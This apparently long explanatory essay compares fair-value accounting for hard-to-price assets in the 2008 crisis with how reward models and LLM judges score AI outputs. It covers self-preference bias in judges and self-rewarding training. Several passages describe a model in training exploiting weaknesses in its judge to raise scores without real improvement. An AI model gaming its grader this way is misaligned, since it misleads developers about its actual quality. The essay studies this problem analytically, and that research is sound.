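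When an asset stops trading, its holder has fewer observable inputs for valuing it, so a transfer to Level 3 does not by itself suggest manipulation. But the transfer gives managers more influence over the asset's value at a time when losses give them more reason to use that influence.

### Different values for the same bond

It is hard to tell from a single bank's accounts whether its managers used that influence. Insurers offer a better test because many own the same bonds and must report a value for each. Sen and Sharma (2020), in *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, studied the corporate bonds of US life insurers from 2004 to 2016. During the crisis, the values that insurers reported for the same bond on the same date grew further apart. These differences were concentrated in bonds that insurers valued with their own models.

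Honest disagreement could explain some of that, but the study used the prices insurers had paid for their bonds to separate disagreement from self-interest. In the accounts they file with regulators, life insurers generally carry bonds at cost. They have to write a bond down if its value seems to have fallen permanently, which becomes more likely once its fair value drops below its carrying value. An insurer that paid $100 for a bond therefore has more reason to report a high fair value than one that paid $80 for the same bond, even though the price each paid has no bearing on what the bond is worth now.

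Insurers that had paid more for their bonds reported higher values, but only for bonds they valued with internal models and only during the crisis. The pattern was stronger at insurers that were short of capital.

The study measured the effect with credit spreads, the extra yield investors demand for the risk of default. A lower spread means a higher price. In 2008, spreads on bonds valued with internal models were about 2.2 percentage points lower than on similar bonds with outside prices or quotes. A five-year $100 bond that pays 6 percent a year is worth about $85 at a yield of 10 percent and about $93 at 7.8 percent. Sen and Sharma estimate that accurate values would have reduced the insurers' capital by a further $9 billion to $18 billion.

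Insurers overstated values less in states whose regulators had more staff and money, but only when several insurers owned the same bond. When only one insurer owned a bond, the regulator had no other insurer's valuation for comparison, and stronger supervision made no apparent difference. After the crisis, the insurers that had relied most on internal models bought more of the bonds that few others held.

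Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018), in *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, found a similar tendency by comparing each insurer's value for a security with the consensus among all its holders. Values were higher when insurers estimated them in-house, and also when an insurer used Level 3 inputs for a security that most holders valued at Level 2. But some publicly traded insurers with inflated values reported Level 2 inputs, which would have made the inflation harder to spot. The data come from 2012 to 2014, according to Koo, who also studied how insurers choose their price sources. Insurers estimated only 5.6 percent of their fixed-income securities themselves in that period. The crisis was over by then, so the incentive to look healthy evidently did not depend on it.

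The consensus can expose an insurer whose values are higher than everyone else's, but not a mistake that all the holders share. Agreement among the rating agencies had the same weakness.

### Were market prices too low?

Banks that resisted write-downs had a serious argument. Market prices can fall below what an asset will eventually pay if the firms that usually buy it run short of cash at the same time. A bank that has to value its holdings at such a price loses capital, and to meet its capital requirement it sells assets into the same weak market. Those sales lower prices further, and other banks then have to use the lower prices. Managers who expect this may sell before others do, which starts the process sooner. On this view, a model that ignores panic prices could be more accurate than the market.

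Accounting rules seem to have affected which insurers sold during the crisis. Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues (2015), in *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?*, compared insurers that had to recognize market values to different degrees. Those that had to recognize them less were less likely to sell asset-backed securities after a downgrade. This supports one step in the fire-sale argument, but it doesn't establish how far the resulting prices were from what the securities were worth.

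Much of the debate concerned the ABX indexes, which each followed 20 subprime mortgage bonds and gave investors a daily price when the bonds themselves hardly traded. Cassano told AIG's investors that the indexes were a poor guide. He said that one Friday in November 2007, the A-rated part of one index rose 22 percent on news of possible government help for homeowners, then fell back within hours and closed up 1 percent. He said the trades behind these swings totaled no more than $100 million.

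The Bank of England also thought the ABX was too pessimistic, estimating in April 2008 that its prices overstated likely losses by more than 20 percent. Laux and Leuz objected in October 2009 that the indices had kept falling and were still well below their April 2008 levels, even though stock markets had recovered substantially. If the April 2008 prices had reflected a passing panic, they would probably have rebounded by then.

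The AAA part of the earliest index rose from 76.54 in late November 2008 to 91.12 in July 2012, according to McDonald and Paulson. That is a rise of 19 percent, or about 5 percent a year, not counting interest and early repayments. It was a good return, but a buyer in 2008 was taking a large risk and might reasonably have asked for that much, so the later rise does not show that the 2008 price was wrong.

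Other evidence of distorted prices has the same problem. During the crisis, investors wanted more compensation for risk and for holding assets they might be unable to sell. This pushed prices down, but the risk was real, and an asset that is hard to sell is worth less to most buyers. Laux and Leuz also cite research by Coval and colleagues that found little sign of fire sales in the market for investment-grade debt. The researchers used stock prices as the benchmark, so they could have missed a distortion that affected both markets.

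### What the CDOs eventually paid

A better test is what happened to a buyer who paid crisis prices and waited. In November 2008, as part of AIG's rescue, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York created a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs that AIG had insured from AIG's trading partners, who gave up their swaps in return. The New York Fed lent the company $24.3 billion. The New York Fed (2012) announced that Maiden Lane III had repaid the loan in full, with interest, by June 2012. The company sold the last of its securities that August, and the Federal Reserve (2012) reported a net gain of about $6.6 billion. AIG also received a share of the profits.

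This gain supports the claim, made in 2008, that the CDOs were worth more than their crisis prices. AIG's Cassano had made a much stronger claim, calling the tranches "money good", meaning that they would pay in full and that any fall in price would reverse. But the securities that Maiden Lane III sold before its final batch brought 56 percent of face value, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Sells Remaining Maiden Lane III Securities* (2012).

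Adirondack 2005-1, one of Maiden Lane III's CDOs, helps explain how Maiden Lane III made so much money while selling at such low prices. McDonald and Paulson give the figures for one of the tranches that AIG had insured. Maiden Lane III paid $82.2 million for $141.4 million of face value, or 58 cents on the dollar. Over the next three and a half years, the tranche repaid $48.8 million of principal at full value and $3.0 million in interest. In July 2012, Maiden Lane III sold the remaining $92.7 million of face value at 62 cents on the dollar, for about $57 million.

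The total gain was about $27 million, or a third of the purchase price. Only about $3.5 million of it came from the price rising from 58 to 62 cents. Most came from principal that was bought at 58 cents on the dollar and repaid in full. So the tranche had been worth more than its 2008 price to someone who could hold it, although the market price of the remaining part had hardly changed. All the payments, including the sale, came to 77 cents per dollar of the original face value.

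McDonald and Paulson reject the "money good" claim. By September 2014, 12 percent of the former Maiden Lane III securities they could follow had suffered permanent write-downs of principal. The recorded losses were small, at 5.6 percent of the principal of securities that had been paid off, but probably incomplete, because senior tranches bear losses last and some CDOs record them only at the end. They also warn against reading too much into a single outcome. Governments and central banks heavily supported markets after 2008, and without that help the same CDOs might have paid less.

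AIG's swaps covered mostly older CDOs, which held fewer of the worst mortgages. The CDO market as a whole did far worse. Cordell and colleagues estimated write-downs of $420 billion, or 65 percent of the $641 billion issued. When they published the estimate in May 2012, 71 percent of those write-downs (about $298 billion) had already happened, and the rest was still a model's forecast. Even super-senior tranches had projected average write-downs of 26 percent if issued in 2004 and 44 percent if issued in 2005. Almost two-thirds of all the CDOs dated from 2006 and 2007.

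These are losses of principal, so a shortage of buyers in 2008 cannot explain them. They show that prices far below face value were broadly justified. They are not enough to determine whether Merrill's tranches were worth 22 or 36 cents, because the 65 percent is an average over all tranches and doesn't account for how long investors waited for the rest of their principal.

### The case that banks valued assets too high

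Laux and Leuz reviewed the evidence available in 2009 and found little sign that banks had written their assets down too far. They concluded that banks had, if anything, kept values too high, especially where the rules gave them more discretion.

Some of the evidence is weak on its own. The Merrill sale is a single case. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn accused Lehman Brothers of writing down its $39 billion of commercial mortgage securities by only 3 percent in a quarter when an index of such securities fell 10 percent, but he was betting against Lehman's shares and would profit if others agreed.

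Share prices provide evidence on many more banks. Three studies found that investors in 2008 valued a dollar of reported Level 3 assets at 20 to 30 percent less than a dollar of Level 1 assets. The discount was smaller at banks with stronger controls or outside valuations, and one of the studies found a larger discount at banks with less capital. These findings fit the idea that investors suspected inflated values, but investors might also have accepted the values and feared that the banks would have to sell in a hurry.

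Laux and Leuz tried to separate these explanations by looking at what happened after October 2008, when governments stepped in to support the banks. Forced sales should then have become less likely, and share prices should have risen relative to the banks' reported net assets, but they continued to fall. By early 2009, the market valued the large bank holding companies in the sample at less than half of their reported net assets. Investors may have expected the recession to get worse, so this evidence is only suggestive, as Laux and Leuz acknowledge.

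The fire-sale objection applies least to a comparison of expected losses on ordinary loans, because it uses no market prices. Laux and Leuz worked out how much banks expected to lose from the fair values they had to disclose for their loans. For each of the four largest US bank holding companies, they compared this figure with four outside forecasts. Every outside forecast exceeded the bank's own figure by at least 45 percent, and some were three times as high. A deliberately cautious government stress test influenced several of the forecasts, but analysts at Goldman Sachs made theirs before the government announced the test.

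Laux and Leuz did not rule out that the rules had been too strict in some cases, and they wrote before anyone knew how Maiden Lane III would turn out. Its profit is evidence that some prices in late 2008 were low, but not that banks used those prices. Laux and Leuz call it a myth that banks marked their mortgage securities directly to market, since banks mostly used models. Pressure from political opponents of fair value nevertheless contributed to a loosening of the rules in April 2009.

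### What "realizable value" can mean in a crisis

In a healthy market, a bond is worth about the same, after allowing for interest and risk, whether its owner sells it today, takes a month to find the best buyer, or keeps it until it pays out. In 2008 these three values were far apart, so a tranche's realizable value depended on who held it and how long they could wait.

Some holders might not have been able to sell at any reasonable price. In November 2008, Goldman Sachs estimated that certain CDOs it held were worth $4.3 billion, well below their face value. In its later account of the AIG rescue, it said it was "far from certain" that it could easily have sold them even at that price.

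Other holders planned to wait but couldn't. Cassano told investors that nothing could compel AIG to sell, and this was true of the swaps themselves. But AIG had to post collateral according to current values, so it needed cash long before anyone knew what the tranches would pay. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008, collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion, and the government rescued it the next day. Life insurers had a similar experience. *Asset Insulators* (Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, 2018) found that in normal times, an insurer's own value fell by as little as 15 cents for each dollar of market value its assets lost, because it could usually hold them until their prices recovered. During the crisis, the insurer's value fell by about a dollar.

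Maiden Lane III could wait to sell its assets because it had a loan from a central bank and a plan to sell only once markets had stabilized. Its sale proceeds are good evidence of what the assets were worth to a patient owner, but weaker evidence of what a bank could have sold them for in 2008, when few buyers had both the money and the patience.

Fair value is the price an asset would bring in an orderly sale under current market conditions. A bank may disregard the price from a forced sale, but it can't use the price it expects after the market recovers. Fair value might be more than a hurried sale would bring and less than the asset eventually pays. For most CDO tranches in 2008, it was the hardest of these three amounts to check, because nobody had observed an orderly sale.

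Similarly, an LLM judge may give a high score to software written by an AI agent that passes its tests that day but proves hard to maintain a year later. Whether the score was right depends on which result it was meant to predict. A developer who decides this only after seeing the results can usually find one that agrees with the judge.

AIG's model valued tranches at or just below $100 in November 2007, when dealers' values ranged from $55 to $90. Forster, an AIG executive, had guessed $80 to $95 that summer. A tranche was worth $100 only if it was almost certain to pay in full and a buyer believed that it was.

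## How reward models and LLM judges produce a score

AI graders have no common unit, so a 7 from a reward model is barely comparable to a 7 from an LLM judge. AIG and the dealers, by contrast, disagreed about the value of CDO tranches, but all were estimating a price in dollars.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry rule

To train a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an early and influential example. For each of 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers, because a single ranking of nine answers supplies 36 pairs.

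The reward model usually starts out as a language model. The developer replaces the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the chance that a person prefers A:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). It gives 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A's score is 1 higher, 88 percent when it is 2 higher and 95 percent when it is 3 higher.

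Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. If A scores 1 point above B and the labeler chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

### What a gap between two scores means

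The rule uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 7 and 6 imply the same 73 percent as scores of 107 and 106, or −3 and −4. The labels therefore can't determine where zero is, so OpenAI set it by shifting all the scores until the answers its labelers had written averaged zero.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the labels don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about cooking, but not to those about tax law, would leave every predicted preference unchanged. So a recipe that scores higher than a piece of tax advice isn't necessarily better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

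A gap of 1 between the scores of two answers to the same prompt corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this depends on a convention, since the rule sets the spread of the logistic curve to 1. With a different spread, the same labels would produce larger or smaller gaps.

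The odds also measure how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not how much better it is. If two letters are identical except that one misspells the recipient's name, nearly everyone will choose the correct one, so the score gap should be large even though the mistake would take a second to fix. If readers split evenly between a brief answer and a thorough one, the gap should be zero, even if every reader has a strong preference.

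The Bradley–Terry rule also requires preferences to be consistent. If 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, the rule implies that 88 percent prefer A to C. If most people prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists consistency among the rule's assumptions, along with the assumptions that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter who does the labeling, and notes that these assumptions often fail in practice.

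The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their rule in 1952, and it is classically used to rank players who compete against one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains why the established theory for that use doesn't carry over directly to reward models. Chess players can be ranked from their records of games, but a reward model must score answers that nobody has compared with anything, so it has to extrapolate from other answers.

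The labels are also uncertain. OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time. (A score gap of 1 gives the same figure by coincidence.) In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers disagreed considerably even when they understood the task in the same way, and many pairs had no clear right answer.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own, because the developer can describe the task in a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two chatbots. It tells the judge to be impartial and consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. The judge must explain its comparison before it names a winner or declares a tie. The prompt also tells it to ignore the order and length of the answers, although this instruction may not work.

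Other judges score one answer at a time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. To get a finer score, they averaged the numbers, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If a judge gives a 10 percent chance to 6, 50 percent to 7 and 40 percent to 8, the score is 7.3.

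Scoring answers one at a time takes less computation than comparing them in pairs when there are many to grade. Liu and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt during training, which takes eight individual scores but 28 comparisons to cover every pair. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to 56. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of AI-written labels, used both orders and averaged the results because the order can affect which answer a judge prefers.

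Liu and colleagues' training method subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each answer's score. If a judge scores all eight two points too high, the error doesn't affect training. The same error would make a published average two points too high, so a judge that is good enough for training may be poor for measurement.

Developers often replace one overall score with a rubric. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The criteria are exactly five artifacts, a different culture and period for each, and engaging language. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the three criteria in Lambert's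 example have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two scores 0.8.

A rubric makes it easier to see where a score came from, but someone still has to choose the criteria and weights. In the training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated an average of 7.4 criteria for each of 402 prompts. Many developers ask a language model to write the rubric instead. One prompt that Lambert quotes gives the model an ideal answer and asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of up to 5 for important content and negative weights for common mistakes. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model in training writes rubrics for its own later training.

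The judge matters as well as the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed only the judge, which meaningfully affected how the trained model behaved. Most earlier work had treated the judge as a fixed technical detail. A judge that only reads an answer may also fail to verify requirements that a simple program could check, so *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that can use tools to check them.

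### Grading against a reference answer

A judge can also compare an answer with one that is known to be good. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much this helps. They collected 435 proofs that AI models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Judges then scored the proofs with different amounts of help. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025:

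| What the judge saw besides the proof | Average error, in points | Average score compared with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 1.68 | 0.92 too high |
| Problem and reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 too high |
| Problem and marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.38 too low |
| All three | 0.96 | About equal |

The marking scheme assigns points to each step of a proof. Without a scheme or a reference solution, all six judges in the study scored proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Adding only the reference solution made little difference for some of them. DeepSeek-R1's scores, for example, were 2.58 points too high without it and 2.45 with it. This may be because a finished solution doesn't show how much credit an incomplete proof deserves.

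These results probably overstate how much the marking schemes improved the judges' mathematics. The experts graded with the same schemes, so a judge that saw them could match the experts' scores partly by applying the same conventions. A language model wrote the schemes using human solutions, and experts considered about 85 percent of them reasonable.

Open problems have no reference answers. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026) tested AI critics on physics problems with known solutions. It notes that on an open problem, researchers would have to replace its correctness score with outside validation, such as a simulation, an experiment or a check by experts.

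### Who writes the labels

OpenAI's contractors supplied the preferences in 2022, but developers soon began using models to supply them too. Lambert traces the practice to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced that year. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, which it called a constitution. A language model, instead of a person, then read each pair of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle from the list. These choices served as preference data.

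*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested a setup without a reward model, in which a general language model scored answers directly during training. This saves the time needed to train a reward model and avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the answers change.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers. They first trained the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade. An earlier version of the model had written those grades, but the researchers kept only examples that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for the next round of training.

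After one round, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better in 55.5 percent of comparisons and the old model's better in 11.7 percent, with ties in the rest. A second round improved the results further. The model's rankings of answers also moved closer to people's rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests the method mostly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

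Some developers now routinely use the same model to answer and to judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model in training judges answers against rubrics, replacing a separate reward model that output only a number. DeepSeek trains the model to judge as well as to answer, and says that this approach needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

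Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, similarly divides scoring in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) between rules, where a program can verify the result, and language models, which judge general tasks. Those judges follow the company's "internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and attractive design. Moonshot uses several rubrics, partly to make it harder for the trained model to exploit any one of them.

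Cost explains much of this shift. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Averaging more labels reduces noise, but it won't remove an error that the same judge makes every time.

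### Sorting scores by their evidence

Since the same model can be a careful grader of one task and a poor grader of another, it makes more sense to sort scores by their evidence than by who or what produced them. The three levels of fair value suggest a way to do it:

| Main evidence for the score | Example | Closest level | How the score could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test that runs or a proof that a program checks | Software passes its tests | Level 1 | The test misses a fault |
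| An expert's reference answer | A judge marks a proof against a known solution | Level 2 | A valid answer takes a different approach |
| A judge's opinion alone | A judge rates an agent's empathy | Level 3 | The judge has a poor idea of empathy |

The analogy is weakest at the top. Under accounting rules, a listed share's closing price is its fair value. But software can pass a test that is faulty or leaves out something users need, and even a computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. These scores still belong at the top because anyone can rerun the test or recheck the proof and get the same result without relying on a judge.

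Grading against a reference answer resembles pricing a bond by comparison with similar bonds. Both methods work best when the match is close. The judge has little to decide when a student's proof follows the published solution, but if the proof takes a new route, the judge must work out whether each step is valid, and the reference may be of little use. A large adjustment can move a bond to Level 3, and the score for an unusual proof arguably belongs there too.

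Reward models are harder to assign to a level because their training labels are observable but concern other answers. When an answer is similar to those the labelers compared, the score resembles a Level 2 value. When it is in a new style or on a subject the labelers never saw, the reward model is extrapolating, and its score is closer to Level 3. Readers can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

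Many scores combine several kinds of evidence. In the museum rubric, a program could count the artifacts, but whether the language is engaging is a matter of opinion. As in the refund example, the lowest-input rule would put the total score at Level 3. Reporting the count separately would preserve the stronger evidence.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed self-improving AI systems and separated those with a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, from those without one. Ten of the systems without such a target used rewards from a game or simulator, and three relied on an expert rubric or review. The survey covered systems with measured results, so it favors tasks that are easy to measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, says that programs can't verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. It also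 cites work in which training on a mixture of checkable and rubric-based rewards did better than training on either alone.

### Where the comparison with Level 3 holds

An opinion-based score resembles a Level 3 value in that its main inputs can't be looked up anywhere. The right weight for empathy in a customer-service rubric can't be observed in a market, just as the default correlation for a CDO couldn't. A developer who doubles that weight can change which of two models scores higher, and an outsider may have no evidence that the old weight was better.

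The people who prepare a score or valuation often benefit when it is high. A developer may choose the judge, the rubric and the test questions for its own model, then use the score to advertise the model or justify its release. Bank managers had similar influence over the values of Level 3 assets, and similar reasons to use it.

A bank can't substitute its own opinion of an asset for the market's, but an AI developer can legitimately score a model by its own criteria, because it may decide what kind of assistant it wants to build. Moonshot's judges follow the company's own criteria, so their scores measure how well the model fits Moonshot's aims. A customer with other aims can't treat those scores as a general measure of quality.

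The incentive to inflate scores is weaker in training. A bank with an inflated mark reports more capital, at least for a while, but a developer that trains on inflated scores may get a worse model and will usually want to know if the scores are inflated. The danger is mostly that training favors any answer that scores well, whether or not anyone meant to inflate the score.

### Where it breaks down

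An AI answer has no exit price, not even a hypothetical one, so no sale could settle whether its helpfulness deserves a 6 or an 8. A reward model's score comes closer to a checkable prediction. If the scores are well calibrated, people comparing two new answers whose scores differ by about 1 should choose the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models on new comparisons, for calibration, and by their effects on later behavior, instead of treating the raw score as a measure of value. Testing against people's choices shows whether the model predicts those choices, but not whether people choose well.

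Developers can test a grader more freely than a bank can test a valuation. They can reverse the order of two answers, or insert a mistake into a good answer and see whether the score falls. Repeated grading is also often cheap. In the *Autorubric* experiment, the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. AIG could and did rerun its model with other assumptions, but it couldn't create a tranche with a known flaw and see what buyers paid for it. However, tests of a grader only find mistakes that the developer thinks to look for.

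Human labels are also available on demand. At Lambert's prices, 1,000 of them would cost between $1,000 and $10,000. If the 1,000 items are a random sample, the labels would be enough to estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, how often a judge agrees with people. Buying a label doesn't affect the other answers, whereas a bank in 2008 could get a real price only by selling an asset, and the sale could lower the value of everything else it held. Labels are still opinions, though, and those from qualified experts can cost far more.

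These differences make AI scores easier to check than Level 3 values, but training pressure makes them easier to distort. A trader might choose favorable assumptions once a quarter, whereas in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judge scored at least 1.2 million answers in a full training run of 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. This gave the model in training many chances to exploit any weakness in the judge, which could raise the score without any real improvement.

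The closest parallel in finance is the CDO managers who picked low-quality securities that looked as good as others. Like a model in training, they changed the product to suit the evaluation. But they worked one deal at a time and knew what they were buying.

### When a score is self-referential

A score is self-referential unless something outside the model that produced the answer, such as a failed test, a reference answer or a person's choice, could have changed it, in which case it is at least partly independent. It doesn't matter much whether the same model writes and grades the answer. For example, a model that runs someone else's test on software it wrote and accurately reports the result is not marking its own work in any important sense.

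*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a completely self-referential score, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives a 60 percent chance to Sydney and 30 percent to Canberra, Sydney scores −0.51 and Canberra −1.20, so training makes the wrong answer even more likely. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is right, but training on it can still help if the model's most probable answers are usually right, because the model then gives them more consistently.

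Most systems combine human judgment with a model's. Human rankings initially influenced the self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues, but later rounds added no new ones, so any error in how it judged answers could carry over from round to round. DeepSeek's model also judges its own answers, but human annotations and rubrics influence how it does so. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly argues that a medical grader's reward is still grounded in human evidence if the grader learned what to reward from medical records, real conversations and professional standards.

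Using a separate judge doesn't guarantee independence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one language model labeled the data for training smaller judges, then evaluated the models those judges had helped to train. The researchers called it the "gold-standard" judge, which was useful for a controlled experiment, but its evaluations still measured agreement with a model. The same problem can arise with people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against evaluating a model with the same group of labelers who supplied its training data, since good results may only show that it has learned their habits.

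A self-critic can also fail simply because it raises false alarms. *RLVP* (2026) compared two training rewards, a fixed rule and a model's criticism of its own behavior. On tasks where all the model's attempts failed, the rule worked in every run and the self-critic had no effect. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, but it also raised false alarms about 6 percent of the time. A frozen copy of the critic did no better, so the cause was the false alarms and not the critic changing along with the model. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that training can tolerate erroneous rewards, so the damage from a given error rate seems to depend on the task and the kind of error.

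Outside evidence also has to carry enough weight to affect the result. AIG's December 2007 estimate started from outside bond prices, but an adjustment that AIG couldn't measure reliably removed most of the loss those prices implied. Similarly, a failed test has little effect on a score if the rubric counts the test for 5 percent and a judge's opinion of the writing for the rest.

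## How graders come to favour outputs like their own

An LLM judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. If a model writes the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons and picks its own answer in exactly those 80, it has made no mistake. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants, so measuring it requires separate evidence of quality. Early studies often lacked that evidence and only counted how often judges picked their own answers.

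### Bias or better answers

Questions with known answers make it easier to distinguish bias from justified preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models picked their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was correct. Judges also picked some of their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they were bad at.

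Even those mistakes may not be self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may not recognize the right answer either, so it might choose a wrong answer about equally often whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a third model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

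Roytburg and colleagues added this control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5 percent, which was 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers.

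Some judges remained biased. When Gemma 2 9B judged answers to open-ended requests, the control reduced its self-preference from 43.5 to 22.9 points, which is still large. These requests had no answer key, so a majority vote of three other language models decided which answers were worse. If those models undervalued something Gemma did well, part of the remaining self-preference could reflect good judgment.

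### Whether stronger judges are fairer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in April, and Tech Times reported on it in June in *When AI Grades AI*, under the headline that smarter models are not fairer judges of their own work. Each of the 20 models in the study answered the same 100 requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

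Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, one of which was its own. It saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a preference only if it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they measured how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the two answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference, in points |
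| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | About 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral. A neutral result isn't always a good sign. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's choice almost always depended on which answer came first, so it rarely chose the same answer twice.

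Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, six favoured their own answers, four favoured others' and three were roughly neutral. This supports the headline in Tech Times but not the article's stronger suggestion that greater capability can make the bias worse. Roytburg and colleagues found a hint of that effect, though only in one model family on one dataset. On open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no self-preference after the control, while larger versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed self-preference of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points.

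The 20-model study also depends on its two scoring models, whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap the researchers treated as equal. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal label for 79.8 percent of a deliberately difficult sample, so many of the "equal" pairs probably were close in quality. Still, some of LongCat's preference for its own answers, or Claude's for others', could reflect real differences that the scoring models missed.

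### Length and style

A judge can favor its own work without recognizing it. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a critique of evaluation with language models, judges tend to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would have written. A language model writes mostly with words to which it assigns high probability, so if it treats probable text as good text, it will overrate its own answers and those of any model that writes in a similar way.

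Length can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues note that judges tend to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds no substance. A judge that writes 600-word answers and favours long ones will usually score its own answer above a 200-word one. It would also score another model's 600-word answer above the short one, so the bias is toward length, but a simple count of wins would make it look like self-preference.

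The baseline in the 20-model study doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although the researchers say it does. Their formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one. The baseline therefore always equals half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, whichever style it prefers. It corrects for judges swayed by order, but a judge that both writes and likes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The swap test has a milder version of this weakness, because the replacement answer is equally poor but may be shorter or plainer.

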